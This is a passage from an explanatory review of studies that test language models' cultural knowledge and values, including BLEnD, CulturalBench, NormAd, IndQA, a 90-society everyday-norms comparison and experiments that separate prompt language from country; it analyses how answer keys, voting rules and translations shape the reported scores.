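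Participants' priorities also changed with the subject. Across the four cultures, they gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and social justice (0.201 against 0.153). In questions about personal life choices, they gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity (0.361 against 0.115). A single national score for conformity would be too low for law and social justice and too high for personal life choices.

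The 53% probably understates somewhat how useful questionnaires are. Yao and colleagues chose situations in which reasonable people could set different priorities, and these are the hardest to predict. They also used a language model to translate participants' own lists of values into Schwartz's ten, which must have introduced some errors. A single decision is also a noisy measure, so a questionnaire that barely predicts one may still predict the average of many. But chatbot users usually want help with one decision, so the result is a serious problem for developers who hope to adapt a model by giving it a country's survey scores.

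Re3Culture also allows a direct comparison between people and models that play them. Naming a culture or a person's characteristics brought the models closer to the participants, but the simulated people varied less than the real ones. The simulated people resembled adults under 45 more than older adults. They also came closer, in nearly all the cultures, to what participants thought their community valued than to what participants valued themselves. This fits the argument from sociolinguistics that models learn a good deal from what people say about a group.

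A multiple-choice answer also leaves out the reasons behind it. One participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean mainly wanted information to be accurate and verifiable, while the Chinese participant was mainly concerned about public safety and social order. They would probably disagree about a true report that caused a panic, but a survey that asked only about misinformation would record the same opinion for both.

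## Tests of cultural knowledge and everyday norms

Tests of cultural knowledge contain hundreds or thousands of questions about customs, such as the common Singaporean practice of reserving a seat with a packet of tissues. These questions look easier to mark than questions about values, because a model either has the information or lacks it. But test designers still have to decide which customs to include, whose answers count, and what to do when people from the same country disagree. Using country as a proxy for culture therefore affects the answer key as well as the questions.

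### From a snack to an answer key

Test designers first choose which cultural groups to cover, and practical limits narrow the choice. Chiu and colleagues, who created CulturalBench, considered only regions with at least ten active workers on Prolific. Such a rule excludes a people with few members online before anyone writes a question.

For BLEnD, Myung and colleagues had at least two people from each of 16 places write 10 to 15 questions on each of six subjects: food, sport, family, education, holidays and leisure, and work. They removed duplicates and questions that could apply to only one place, which left 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They then replaced "your country" with the name of each place and translated the questions, producing 15,000 short-answer questions in 13 languages. Using the same templates everywhere makes the places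 comparable, but it excludes customs that have no counterpart elsewhere.

The annotators, usually five per question, were native speakers who had spent more than half their lives in the place they were asked about, although the researchers could not fully meet this condition for North Korea. Reviewers then removed answers based on a misunderstanding, merged answers that meant the same thing, such as "go to bed" and "sleep", and counted how many annotators gave each answer.

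Suppose three Greek annotators say that preschool children snack on fruit, one says biscuits and one says yoghurt. A model that answers "yoghurt" gets the short-answer question right, because one vote is enough. In the multiple-choice version, only "fruit" is correct, and the wrong options come from other countries' answers. Myung and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions if no answer had more than one vote. They also dropped a question for every country if any annotator, in any country, had marked it "not applicable to our culture". The multiple-choice test therefore leaves out some of the largest differences within and between countries.

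The mix of subjects also varies by country. Of Iran's 3,699 multiple-choice questions, 2,135 are about holidays and leisure and only 50 are about family. About a quarter of the questions for the United States are about holidays and leisure. Models generally did worse on holidays and food than on work and education, so a simple comparison of the two countries' scores would partly reflect their different mixes of subjects.

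Myung and colleagues tested 16 models in 2024. On short-answer questions in the local language, the models averaged 79% for the United States, 69% for Spain, 51% for Iran, 42% for North Korea, 21% for Northern Nigeria and 12% for Ethiopia. The Ethiopian questions were in Amharic, so that score also reflects how well the models handled Amharic. GPT-4, the best model, scored about 32 percentage points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, although the two countries share a language.

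The researchers also had people read samples of GPT-4's wrong answers, and these readers judged 48% of the sampled answers about Ethiopia to be stereotypical. For West Java, GPT-4 repeatedly answered questions about food with "Seblak", a well-known local dish. It also invented a famous Azerbaijani basketball player.

### An easy and a hard version of the same question

Chiu and colleagues wanted questions that would be difficult for models. Participants described a custom from their own experience, and an AI assistant turned it into a question with four options. The participants then tried the question on a model and revised it to make it harder. One of the resulting questions is "What do Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats?", and its options include tissues and a book.

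In the easy version of CulturalBench, the model picks one of four options, so guessing gives 25%. In the hard version, it judges each option separately as true or false, and gets credit only if all four judgements are right. Guessing then gives 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The best of the 29 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 89.6% on the easy version and 61.4% on the hard one, compared with 92.4% for people.

The easy version overstates what models know. Chiu and colleagues wrote a program that ignored the question and chose the option whose embedding was closest to that of the country's name. It scored 40%. The hard version can have the opposite effect. If a model judged 88.5% of the statements correctly, and its mistakes were independent of each other, it would get all four right only about 61% of the time:

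0.885⁴ ≈ 0.61

Models had more trouble with questions that have more than one right answer. People in China usually eat with chopsticks, for example, but they also use spoons. On the 142 questions of this kind, the models averaged 21% in the hard version, compared with 50% on the rest. The gap for people was only six percentage points. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models tend to settle on the most typical answer.

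On CulturalBench, Chinese and European models did no better than GPT-4o on questions about their own regions. In Myung and colleagues' BLEnD study, however, the Chinese model Qwen scored highest on questions about China. Language may explain the difference, because those BLEnD questions were in Chinese and CulturalBench is in English. The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are not a guide to current ones.

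### What a majority vote discards

Five people checked each CulturalBench question. They were nationals of the country it covered and had mostly lived there before the age of 18. They could choose several options, say that none was correct, or say that they didn't know. Chiu and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer. This reduced the set from more than 3,000 questions to 1,696.

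Some of the discarded questions were probably bad ones. Others may have been about customs that only part of a country follows. Suppose that each annotator is a random member of the population and chooses one answer. If a share p of the population would choose a particular answer, the chance that at least four of the five annotators choose it is:

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If 90% of people share a custom, the chance that at least four of five annotators will agree on it, as the rule requires, is 92%. If 60% share it, the chance is only 34%, so the test would usually leave it out even though most people follow it. The rule can also suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. If a country is evenly split between two answers, at least four of the five annotators will happen to agree on one of them 37.5% of the time. A model that gave the other answer would then lose points, although half the country would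 give it too.

The filter also helps to explain the high human score, because the questions on which people disagreed most are no longer in the test.

A question about Wales can fail because most annotators from the United Kingdom live elsewhere and don't know the answer. Chiu and colleagues therefore sent such questions to people in Wales. They did the same for some groups in the United States, but for most other countries they could not select people by region or ethnic group on Prolific. CulturalBench, for instance, has a question about how young Yoruba people greet their elders, which it counts under Nigeria. Most Nigerians are not Yoruba, so being Nigerian is weak evidence that an annotator knows the answer.

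### Etiquette from an atlas

*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* uses four framings of culture, and classes BLEnD and CulturalBench as tests of knowledge and NormAd as a test of preference. NormAd contains 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. For each story, a model answers "yes", "no" or "neutral" to whether a character's behaviour is socially acceptable.

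NormAd takes its answers from the Cultural Atlas, a website that several Australian organisations set up to inform the Australian public about other cultures. The Atlas's writers interviewed members of the communities and had community experts, religious leaders and academics check the entries. NormAd used GPT-4 to turn these entries into stories in which characters follow a rule, break it or do something unrelated to it.

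In one story set in Egypt, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The correct answer to whether this is acceptable is "no", because the Atlas advises guests to leave a little food as a sign of abundance and appreciation. Models receive one of three amounts of help: the country alone, the country with a general value, or the rule itself. The value for this story is respect and appreciation for the host's effort, which is exactly what Michael is trying to express, so the hint could easily lead a model to the wrong answer.

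The best models scored 51% to 56% when given only the country and 59% to 63% when also given the value. Guessing would score 33%. With the rule, GPT-4 scored 87.6%, though it may have had an advantage because it had written the stories. These figures also come from models of 2024 and earlier.

The human checks mostly tested whether the stories matched the Atlas. Workers from the United States, Mexico and India examined a sample of 300 stories and approved 84% on average. They could tell whether a story fitted the rule about leaving food, but few would have known whether Egyptians follow it. People from China, India and South Korea did judge stories about their own countries and got 91.6% right, but each country had only 12 stories. A model loses points for an accurate answer where the Atlas is out of date or describes only the dominant custom.

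The "neutral" label causes another difficulty. In a story set in Mexico, Alex shares his lunch with a friend who arrives unexpectedly. The story is labelled neutral because the rule paired with it concerns compliments about food. A model that calls Alex's behaviour acceptable is marked wrong, though most people would probably agree with it. The best models averaged only 42% on neutral stories, even when they had the rule. People given the rule scored 98%, so the task is possible, but a model's mistake on a story like this one may be due more to the labels than to ignorance of Mexican culture.

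### Questions from specialists

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents 2,278 questions about India, which 261 Indian experts wrote and reviewed. The questions cover 10 subjects, from food to law and ethics, in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The experts include a Telugu screenwriter, a chess grandmaster and a professor who specialises in the temples of Odisha.

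Models answer in their own words. For each question, experts listed what a good answer should include or avoid and gave each item a number of points. A language model then checks the answer against the list:

score = points for the criteria met / total points available

This allows partial credit, and experts can reward an answer that mentions regional differences. But the experts reviewed and corrected each other's work until they approved it, so a reader can't tell from the score whether they had disagreed.

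The website Parameter reports that GPT-5 scored below 40% on IndQA. The score is low partly because OpenAI tried the questions on its strongest models at the time and kept only those that most of the models failed to answer acceptably, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 lacked most knowledge about India. OpenAI acknowledges that this selection could put its own models at a disadvantage against competitors' models. It also warns against comparing scores between languages, because each language has different questions. IndQA is more useful for checking whether one company's models improve over time.

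| Test | Demographic proxy | Semantic proxy | Source of the answers | Treatment of a minority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD, short answers | Country or region, and language | Six areas of daily life | Five local annotators | Correct if one annotator gave it |
| BLEnD, multiple choice | Country or region | The same six areas | The same annotators | Incorrect |
| CulturalBench | Country or region | 17 topics, from food to politics | Five people who grew up there | Incorrect without four votes |
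| NormAd | Country | Etiquette | The Cultural Atlas | Incorrect unless the Atlas includes it |
| IndQA | India and its languages | Ten subjects | Specialists | Depends on the criteria |

### Changing the gift

A model can answer a question about a custom correctly without being able to apply the custom to a slightly different case. Huang, Yang and Zhang (2025) checked for this in *MCEval* by rewriting questions. In one question, a Japanese guest gives a Chinese friend a clock as a birthday present, and the model has to say whether this respects the friend's traditions. The correct answer is "no", because a clock is an unlucky gift in China. In one rewritten version, the guest gives a box of tea, which changes the answer to "yes". In another, the guest is American, and the answer is still "no".

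Automated agents wrote, translated and checked all the questions, which cover 13 cultures. These are the average scores on the English versions of the questions about customs:

| Model | Original | Changed so that the answer reverses | Changed so that the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84% | 57% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 50% | 85% |

Huang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models had already seen the cultural material in training. That explanation is doubtful because the models did almost as well when only the guest's nationality changed, so they did not depend on the exact wording. And a model that learned from its training text that clocks are unlucky gifts has still learned a Chinese custom, which is what the test is meant to measure.

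A tendency to find fault would explain the results better. On questions about Chinese culture in English, DeepSeek-V3 scored 90% on the originals but only 35% when the answer reversed, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. If most of the original answers are "no", as in the clock example, a model that objected to everything would do well on the originals and fail the reversed versions. The models in NormAd showed the opposite pattern, doing better on acceptable behaviour than on violations. The wording of the questions may encourage fault-finding, since asking whether a gift respects someone's traditions suggests that it might not.

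Whatever the cause, the result is a good reason to test customs in pairs, because a user who asks about gifts needs to know both that tea is fine and that a clock is not.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Norms are often a matter of degree, which right-or-wrong questions can't capture. In the Global Study of Everyday Norms, a survey from 2023 and 2024, 25,422 participants in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The scenarios, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park, combine 15 behaviours with 10 situations.

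Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared the survey with estimates from four models. They asked each model to estimate the average rating people in a named society would give, which is what the survey measured, and repeated the question five times for every scenario and society. They tested GPT-5 first and publicly registered two predictions based on its results before testing the other three models. Both predictions proved correct.

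Within a society, the models' estimates of what is appropriate closely matched the survey's ratings, with an average correlation of 0.83 to 0.87. The models were much worse at estimating how societies differ.

#### Size and pattern

An estimate of cultural differences can be wrong in two ways. Suppose the survey finds that people in society A disapprove of a behaviour, people in B are neutral and people in C approve. The table shows the survey's averages and three possible sets of estimates. The size ratio is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by the standard deviation of the survey averages.

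| | A | B | C | Size ratio | Correlation with survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1 | 0 | +1 | | |
| Differences too small | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Societies in the wrong order | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Both errors | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

Multiplying the differences by 2.5 corrects them if their only error is being too small, but multiplying by a positive number can't correct the order of the societies.

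The four models made both errors:

| Model | Size ratio | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The differences between societies in the models' replies were, on average, less than half as large as those in the survey. Sampling error in the survey explains only a little of this, since Eriksson and colleagues still found ratios of 0.47 to 0.54 after correcting for it. When they corrected for noise in both the survey and the models' replies, the correlations between the two were 0.26 to 0.40.

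The weak correlations are the more serious problem. A forecaster who knows little about how societies differ should keep the estimates close together, because large differences in the wrong places do more harm than small ones. If k is the size ratio and r the correlation, the squared error in the estimated differences, as a share of the real variance, is:

error = 1 + k² − 2kr

A program that gave all 90 societies the same rating would have an error of 1. Using the averages in the table as a rough guide, the error is about 0.98 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the models' estimates of the differences between societies were hardly better than assuming there were none. Stretching GPT-5's estimated differences to the right size would raise its error to about 1.46. Developers would have to improve the estimates of which societies rate higher or lower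 before it made sense to correct the size of the differences.

#### Kissing and newspapers

The averages combine behaviours with very different correlations. For GPT-5, the mean correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The four models ranked the behaviours in much the same order.

The survey had also asked what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would object to. The models did better on scenarios that participants associated with vulgarity. The correlation between vulgarity and accuracy was 0.48 to 0.54 after Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for how much societies differ on each scenario. The models had no similar advantage on behaviour that participants called inconsiderate or senseless.

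A possible explanation is that people write more about how different cultures view kissing in public than about where it is acceptable to read a newspaper. This fits the argument from sociolinguistics that people leave out of text what they take for granted. But the evidence is limited because the test covered only 15 behaviours. The result also shows how much the choice of semantic proxy matters, because a test of only kissing and flirting would have made the models look far more accurate.

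#### Richer and poorer societies

The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies. Eriksson and colleagues removed any general tendency to rate a society's norms as too strict or too permissive, then compared the remaining error with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure based on income, education and life expectancy. The correlations ranged from −0.52 to −0.77.

More developed societies also tended to have less unusual norms and a wider spread between their highest- and lowest-rated scenarios. When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for both, most or all of the link with development disappeared. The spread matters because the models' estimates within a society varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the real ratings, which produces larger errors where people rate most things moderately.

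The adjustment weakens the case that models have less information about poorer societies, but it can't settle the question, since development and spread are closely related. Whatever the reason, users in less developed societies still get less accurate estimates.

#### Algeria and Saudi Arabia

Translation could explain some of the differences between societies in the survey. Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner comparison because participants in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Eriksson and colleagues tested how closely each model's estimate of the difference between the two countries tracked the real difference. A slope of 1 would mean the model fully recovered the difference, and a slope of 0 would mean it recovered none of it. The slopes ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 with English prompts and from −0.19 to 0.06 with Arabic prompts.

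None of the models, then, distinguished between the two societies' norms, and asking in Arabic did not help. This result calls for caution because the comparison used only about 30 scenarios. It also left out kissing, the behaviour that models estimate best, because the survey did not cover it in Saudi Arabia.

#### The models' own America

When the prompt named no society, three models gave ratings closest to the ones they gave for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to the ones it gave for Australia, followed by the United States.

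But the default ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual ratings. When Eriksson and colleagues ranked the 90 societies by how close their survey ratings were to each model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th. The default therefore resembles the models' portrayal of the United States more than it resembles what Americans said. A researcher who compared the default only with survey data could miss this resemblance.

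#### A survey of students

The survey did not use representative samples. On average, 70% of the participants in each society were students, and the mean age was 28. If students have different norms from other people, a model could estimate a country's norms correctly and still appear wrong.

Eriksson and colleagues give several reasons to think this isn't the main problem. In 54 societies with enough students, the students' average ratings correlated at 0.98 with those of the full sample. This is weak evidence, because students made up most of the full sample. A better check was to ask GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general. Its mean correlation with the students' ratings rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. The survey's results on belief in God and two other values also agreed fairly well with nationally representative surveys, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.85. Nobody has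 made the same check for the everyday norms, so the exact figures for each country remain uncertain.

#### Twenty years of change

The researchers also asked the models to estimate norms twenty years earlier, and compared the implied changes with an older survey of 26 of the same societies. GPT-5 got the direction of change right for 52% of scenarios, fewer than the 56% it would have got right by predicting that every behaviour had become more acceptable. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 65% right.

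Most of what the other models got right came from one behaviour, listening to music on headphones. Without it, the correlation between GPT-5's estimated changes and the measured ones fell from 0.24 to −0.08. Newer models have similar trouble with changes in national values. However, the two surveys also differed in participants and questionnaires, so not all of the measured change is a change in norms.

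### Culture as trivia

*Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) objects to the "trivia-centered paradigm", in which researchers treat culture as a collection of isolated facts or values. It argues that culture also affects tasks that nobody labels as cultural. In Korea, for example, an email to a superior often begins with a remark about the season or the weather, which tests of email writing based on English habits rarely take into account. The paper also cites a finding that 28% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, require culturally sensitive knowledge.

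Oh and colleagues also object to the scoring. Accuracy scoring allows only one correct answer, so it penalises valid but less common replies. Scores for isolated answers also don't measure how a model behaves in conversation. For example, a Korean translation of "Good question!" can be grammatical and still sound awkward, because it follows English conversational habits. They want researchers to examine every part of an evaluation for cultural assumptions and to design tasks with the people who will use the system. They don't test whether such evaluations would predict users' experiences better than existing benchmarks do.

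The point about ordinary tasks is convincing, because a model could get full marks on CulturalBench and still write an email that offends a Korean manager. The objection to single answers is strongest against CulturalBench, where a custom that most people follow can fail the vote. It is weaker against BLEnD's short-answer questions, which accept minority answers, and hardly applies to the study by Eriksson and colleagues, which used average ratings, although averages also hide disagreement.

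Oh and colleagues also cite research in which Chinese and Japanese participants preferred the middle of a rating scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. Some of the differences between societies in the norms survey could therefore come from rating habits, the same problem of measurement invariance that affects values surveys.

Recall tests remain useful mainly for finding gaps. A model with no information about the Chinese taboo on giving clocks can't warn a user who plans to give one, and even a model with that information may not mention it if the user only asks for help with wrapping paper. A wrong answer is therefore stronger evidence of how the model will perform in use than a right one, provided the answer key is sound.

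A model's wrong answers can also be more informative than its score. Oh and colleagues cite GPT-4's repeated answer "Seblak" as an example of what standard metrics miss, but Myung and colleagues found it through a recall test, by having people read the wrong answers.

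## Experiments that separate language from country

Asking in Arabic did not help models tell apart the norms of Algeria and Saudi Arabia, two countries where people speak Arabic. Language is still one of the two most common demographic proxies. It is convenient, and because people write about local life mostly in the local language, a question in Korean might lead a model to draw on more Korean text. If this worked well, any multilingual model would adapt to its users' cultures automatically.

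Languages and countries often don't match. Spain shares Spanish with most of Latin America, and Egypt shares Arabic with Morocco and Iraq. India and Nigeria each have hundreds of languages, and English is an official language in both. Testing a model in Hindi gives little evidence of how it answers Tamil speakers, and a chatbot may answer a Hausa speaker who writes in English as if she were American. Migration also separates language from country, so a woman from a Turkish-speaking family in Berlin may ask in German about a Turkish wedding. Test designers usually write in a standard variety of a language. A test in standard written Arabic, which hardly anyone speaks at home, may not show how a model would answer a Moroccan who writes the way she talks.

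Researchers who pair each language with one country generally know that the pairing is imperfect. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) pair English with the United States and Arabic with Egypt, and acknowledge that both choices are problematic.

### The crossed design

Many multilingual tests ask about China in Chinese and about the United States in English, so the language and the country change together. In a crossed design, researchers vary them independently. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, did this with everyday questions from BLEnD. One of their examples gives four cells:

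| | About the United States | About China |
|---|---|---|
| **In English** | At what age do kids start preschool in the US? | At what age do kids start preschool in China? |
| **In Chinese** | The question about the US, in Chinese | The question about China, in Chinese |

Comparing the cells in a row shows whether a model does better on one country than the other when the language stays the same. Comparing the cells in a column shows the effect of language when the country stays the same. Chinese children start preschool at the same age whatever language the question is in, so the model's answer shouldn't change with the language.

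A difference within one column doesn't prove that Chinese has a special link with knowledge about China, because the model may simply be better at Chinese in general. To check, researchers can compare the two columns:

link = (China in Chinese − China in English) − (US in Chinese − US in English)

Suppose a model scores 70% on questions about China when asked in Chinese and 62% when asked in English, but on questions about the United States it scores 72% in Chinese and 80% in English. Using Chinese instead of English raises its score by 8 points for China and lowers it by 8 points for the United States, so the link between language and country is 8 − (−8) = 16 percentage points. If using Chinese raised both scores by 8 points, the link would be zero.

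Answers to questions about values should be interpreted differently. A model may reasonably treat the prompt's language as a clue to who is asking when no country is named. Naming a country makes that clue unnecessary, so any remaining difference between languages is harder to justify.

*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) uses a crossed design to study values, pairing English and Chinese prompts each with an American, a Chinese or no stated culture. Studies that cover more countries tend to leave out mismatched combinations, such as a Hindi prompt from someone in Germany. Those combinations would help show how models treat migrants.

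### Everyday facts and disputed inventions

Ying and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several small open models, in seven languages. They used 500 short-answer questions for each combination of language and country. To limit costs, they compared each language only with English.

On questions about China, the models scored an average of 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English. They scored 15.7 points higher in the local language on questions about Indonesia, but 0.95 points lower in Persian than in English on questions about Iran. Models also did best on American questions in English. These results are surprising because models often do better in English on general tests. Llama-3-8B, for instance, solved 77% of a set of mathematics problems in English and 60% in Chinese.

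Even when the questions were in Spanish, seven of the eight models scored higher on topics about the United States than on topics about Spain. The gap was one point for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost 16 points for Llama-3-8B.

The scoring may have exaggerated the link between language and country. Local annotators supplied BLEnD's accepted answers, and responses to the English versions of the questions are scored against translations of those answers. An Indonesian dish may have one usual name in Indonesian but several descriptions in English, so a correct English answer is more likely to be missing from the list. Chinese translations of American answers could have the same problem. Four researchers checked 100 of the new translations and gave nearly all of them full marks, but a list of accurate translations can still omit other correct answers.

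Ying and colleagues also looked inside two small models, a white-box approach that the 2024 survey had found missing from research on culture. For each question, they identified the five most active neurons (individual computing units) in each layer of the model. They then calculated what share of the neurons active in Chinese were not active for the same question in English:

share = neurons active only in Chinese / all neurons active in Chinese

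In most cases where the local language improved the score, this share was higher for questions about the local country than for questions about the United States. The local language may therefore give a model access to information that English doesn't. But Spanish didn't fit the pattern, and the researchers didn't test whether switching off the language-specific neurons would remove the advantage.

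Language can also affect which of several defensible answers a model gives. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Chinese models, about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one nation claims. The prompts were in 12 languages. Some were open questions, such as who invented the radio, and others named two candidates. Another language model recorded whom each of the 75,896 answers mentioned.

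| Claimant | Invention | Associated language | Mentioned in that language | Mentioned in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Movable type | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Wright brothers | Aeroplane | English | 99% | 98% |

After adjusting for answer length and other factors, the odds that a model mentioned a claimant were 1.80 times as high in that claimant's associated language as in other languages (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43). For someone mentioned 48% of the time in other languages, that would raise the rate to about 62%. The effect was larger for Popov and negligible for the best-known English-speaking figures, whom models mentioned in every language. As a control, the researchers included magnetic resonance imaging, whose main claimants all have English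 as their associated language, and found little or no effect.

The language of a prompt doesn't necessarily identify the user's country. Santos-Dumont was Brazilian, but Guey and colleagues point out that a class in Lisbon might also ask about him in Portuguese.

### Emotions and values

An early study of emotions, *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023), compared how models represented 271 emotions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. It measured the distances between emotions in each language and correlated these distances across languages. The correlation between English and Japanese was only 0.055 in models trained on a single language, but 0.485 in a multilingual model. Spanish and Chinese also correlated more strongly with English in the multilingual model. Some of the contrast could come from differences in the single-language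 models' training data, but the results suggest that multilingual training can blur differences between languages.

Tarek Naous and colleagues (2024) similarly found that models kept using Western reference points even when people wrote to them in Arabic. However, Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that a model's values were fairly consistent within one language but could differ between English and Chinese.

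Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested whether such differences bring a model closer to the people who speak the language. They gave ten models 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey, in 11 languages. The models were from 2025 or earlier and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large. They compared three types of prompt. One, in the local language, asked for the perspective of "a human". The other two asked for the perspective of a person from the country, one in the local language and one in English.

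For each question or Hofstede dimension, they calculated the correlation between the models' answers for the 11 countries and people's average answers. These are the averages:

| Prompt | Hofstede's dimensions | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, country named | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, country named | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Switching language changed the answers about as much as naming the country did, but the changes matched actual differences between people in those countries much less closely. Counting how often a model's answers change with language would therefore be a poor measure of its cultural sensitivity.

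Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also compared the models' answers to 23 World Values Survey questions with each country's pattern of answers. When the prompt was in Arabic and named no country, the models' answers had a correlation of 0.26 with Egypt's and 0.69 with those of the United States. For Hindi, the correlations were 0.25 with India and 0.70 with the United States. These results fit the earlier finding about Western defaults. Asking in English for an Arab perspective raised the correlation with Egypt to 0.48, but asking for an Indian perspective gave a correlation of only 0.20 with India.

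On this second measure, English no longer had a clear advantage. The average correlation with the intended country was 0.55 when an English prompt named the country, 0.57 when a local-language prompt named it, and 0.47 when a local-language prompt did not. Naming the country is therefore more reliable than using the local language alone, but which language works best depends on the country and the measure.

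Naming a country can also bring out stereotypes. Only 25% of Japanese respondents chose hard work as an important quality for children, the lowest share of the 11 countries. The models chose it 51% of the time when prompted in Japanese with no country named, and 72% to 73% of the time when the prompt asked for a Japanese person's view.

### Newer models and ten dilemmas

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice instead of giving them a questionnaire. The ten dilemmas concerned matters such as an arranged marriage, a woman's career and whether to challenge a manager. The study covered ten countries and four types of prompt:

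| | No country named | Country named ("I am from India") |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | One baseline for all countries | Tested for nine countries |
| **Local language** | Tested for nine countries | Tested for nine countries |

Two other language models rated each piece of advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Their ratings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575.

The clearest test of language compares the two prompts that name the same country, one in English and one in the local language. Claude's advice was 0.144 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.139 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's was 0.094 points more individualist, which was not statistically significant. The differences are small, and after a standard correction for testing three models, Claude's would be borderline and Gemini's would no longer be significant.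 If language reliably conveyed a user's culture, the models should have shifted in the same direction.

Naming the country had a larger effect than switching to the local language. Compared with the English baseline, naming the country made advice more collectivist by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations, depending on the model. Switching to the local language without naming the country moved it by 0.32 to 0.75. These estimates are less certain because the baseline had only ten answers per model.

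Jeripity Venkata used English as the local language for Nigeria and acknowledges that this makes it impossible to separate language from country there. The "local language" prompt without a country is identical to the baseline, so a third of the answers that count towards Nigeria's result were replies to prompts with no clue that the user was Nigerian. The study reports its largest gap between advice and local values for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and these answers may have inflated it. Prompts in Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo would have avoided the problem for at least some Nigerians.

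Across all the countries, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey values, after both were converted to a five-point scale. This figure depends heavily on how the study matched dilemmas with survey questions. For instance, it compared advice about an arranged marriage with opinions on divorce, and the same score may not represent the same degree of individualism on both. With only ten dilemmas, the choice of topics also matters. The advice was 1.85 points more individualist than the survey on women's careers after marriage, but 0.26 points more collectivist on challenging a manager. The comparison between languages avoids the matching problem because it doesn't use survey data.

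Other tests of newer models give little reason to rely on language alone. When Wedgwood and colleagues added a country to prompts that had given only the language, the answers often changed substantially, but not always toward those of people who live there.

### Does a translated question ask the same thing?

The World Values Survey asks whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté translated the official German version back into English as sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships. The official Arabic version asks about sex outside a formal (marital) relationship. An unmarried couple who have lived together for ten years might fall under the Arabic question but not the German one. A model's lower rating in Arabic could therefore reflect Arab values or the difference in the question. Surveys of people have the same problem of measurement invariance.

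The researchers kept the official wording, which is sensible for comparing models with survey respondents, who answered the same version, but makes comparisons between languages less reliable. One check would be to translate the German and Arabic versions back into English and give both to the model. If its answers to the two English versions differed as much as its German and Arabic answers had, the wording would be the likely cause.

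Translation may also explain an example from Havaldar and colleagues. They asked GPT-4, in English, how someone living in Japan would feel about confronting a friend at the friend's home. The reply described nervousness and a wish to resolve the issue. When they asked in Japanese without naming the country, the reply described the confrontation as fun, exciting and a good way to deepen a friendship. An annotator judged this culturally inappropriate. But the Japanese prompt used "taiketsu", which can also mean a contest or match, so the reply may have been about friends playing a game.

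Language can also affect whether a model answers at all. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked questions without specifying a perspective, GPT-4 gave a usable answer 91% of the time in English but only 36% of the time in Persian. The gap probably has more to do with how developers trained GPT-4 to respond in each language than with Iranian values.

Even a change in the expected direction may come from patterns in the training text. If Russian texts often mention Popov alongside the radio, a model can learn to name him in Russian without having any broader Russian perspective. Guey and colleagues tried to test part of this explanation by measuring the length of each inventor's Wikipedia article in each language. Controlling for article length reduced the odds ratio only from 1.59 to 1.50, so it explains little of the effect. But Wikipedia is a small part of what models learn from, and the researchers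 had no access to the rest.

The models also replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so it is unclear whether reading the question in Russian or writing the answer in Russian makes a model more likely to mention Popov. Guey and colleagues recommend varying the question's language while keeping the answer's language the same.

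## Experiments in adapting models to a culture

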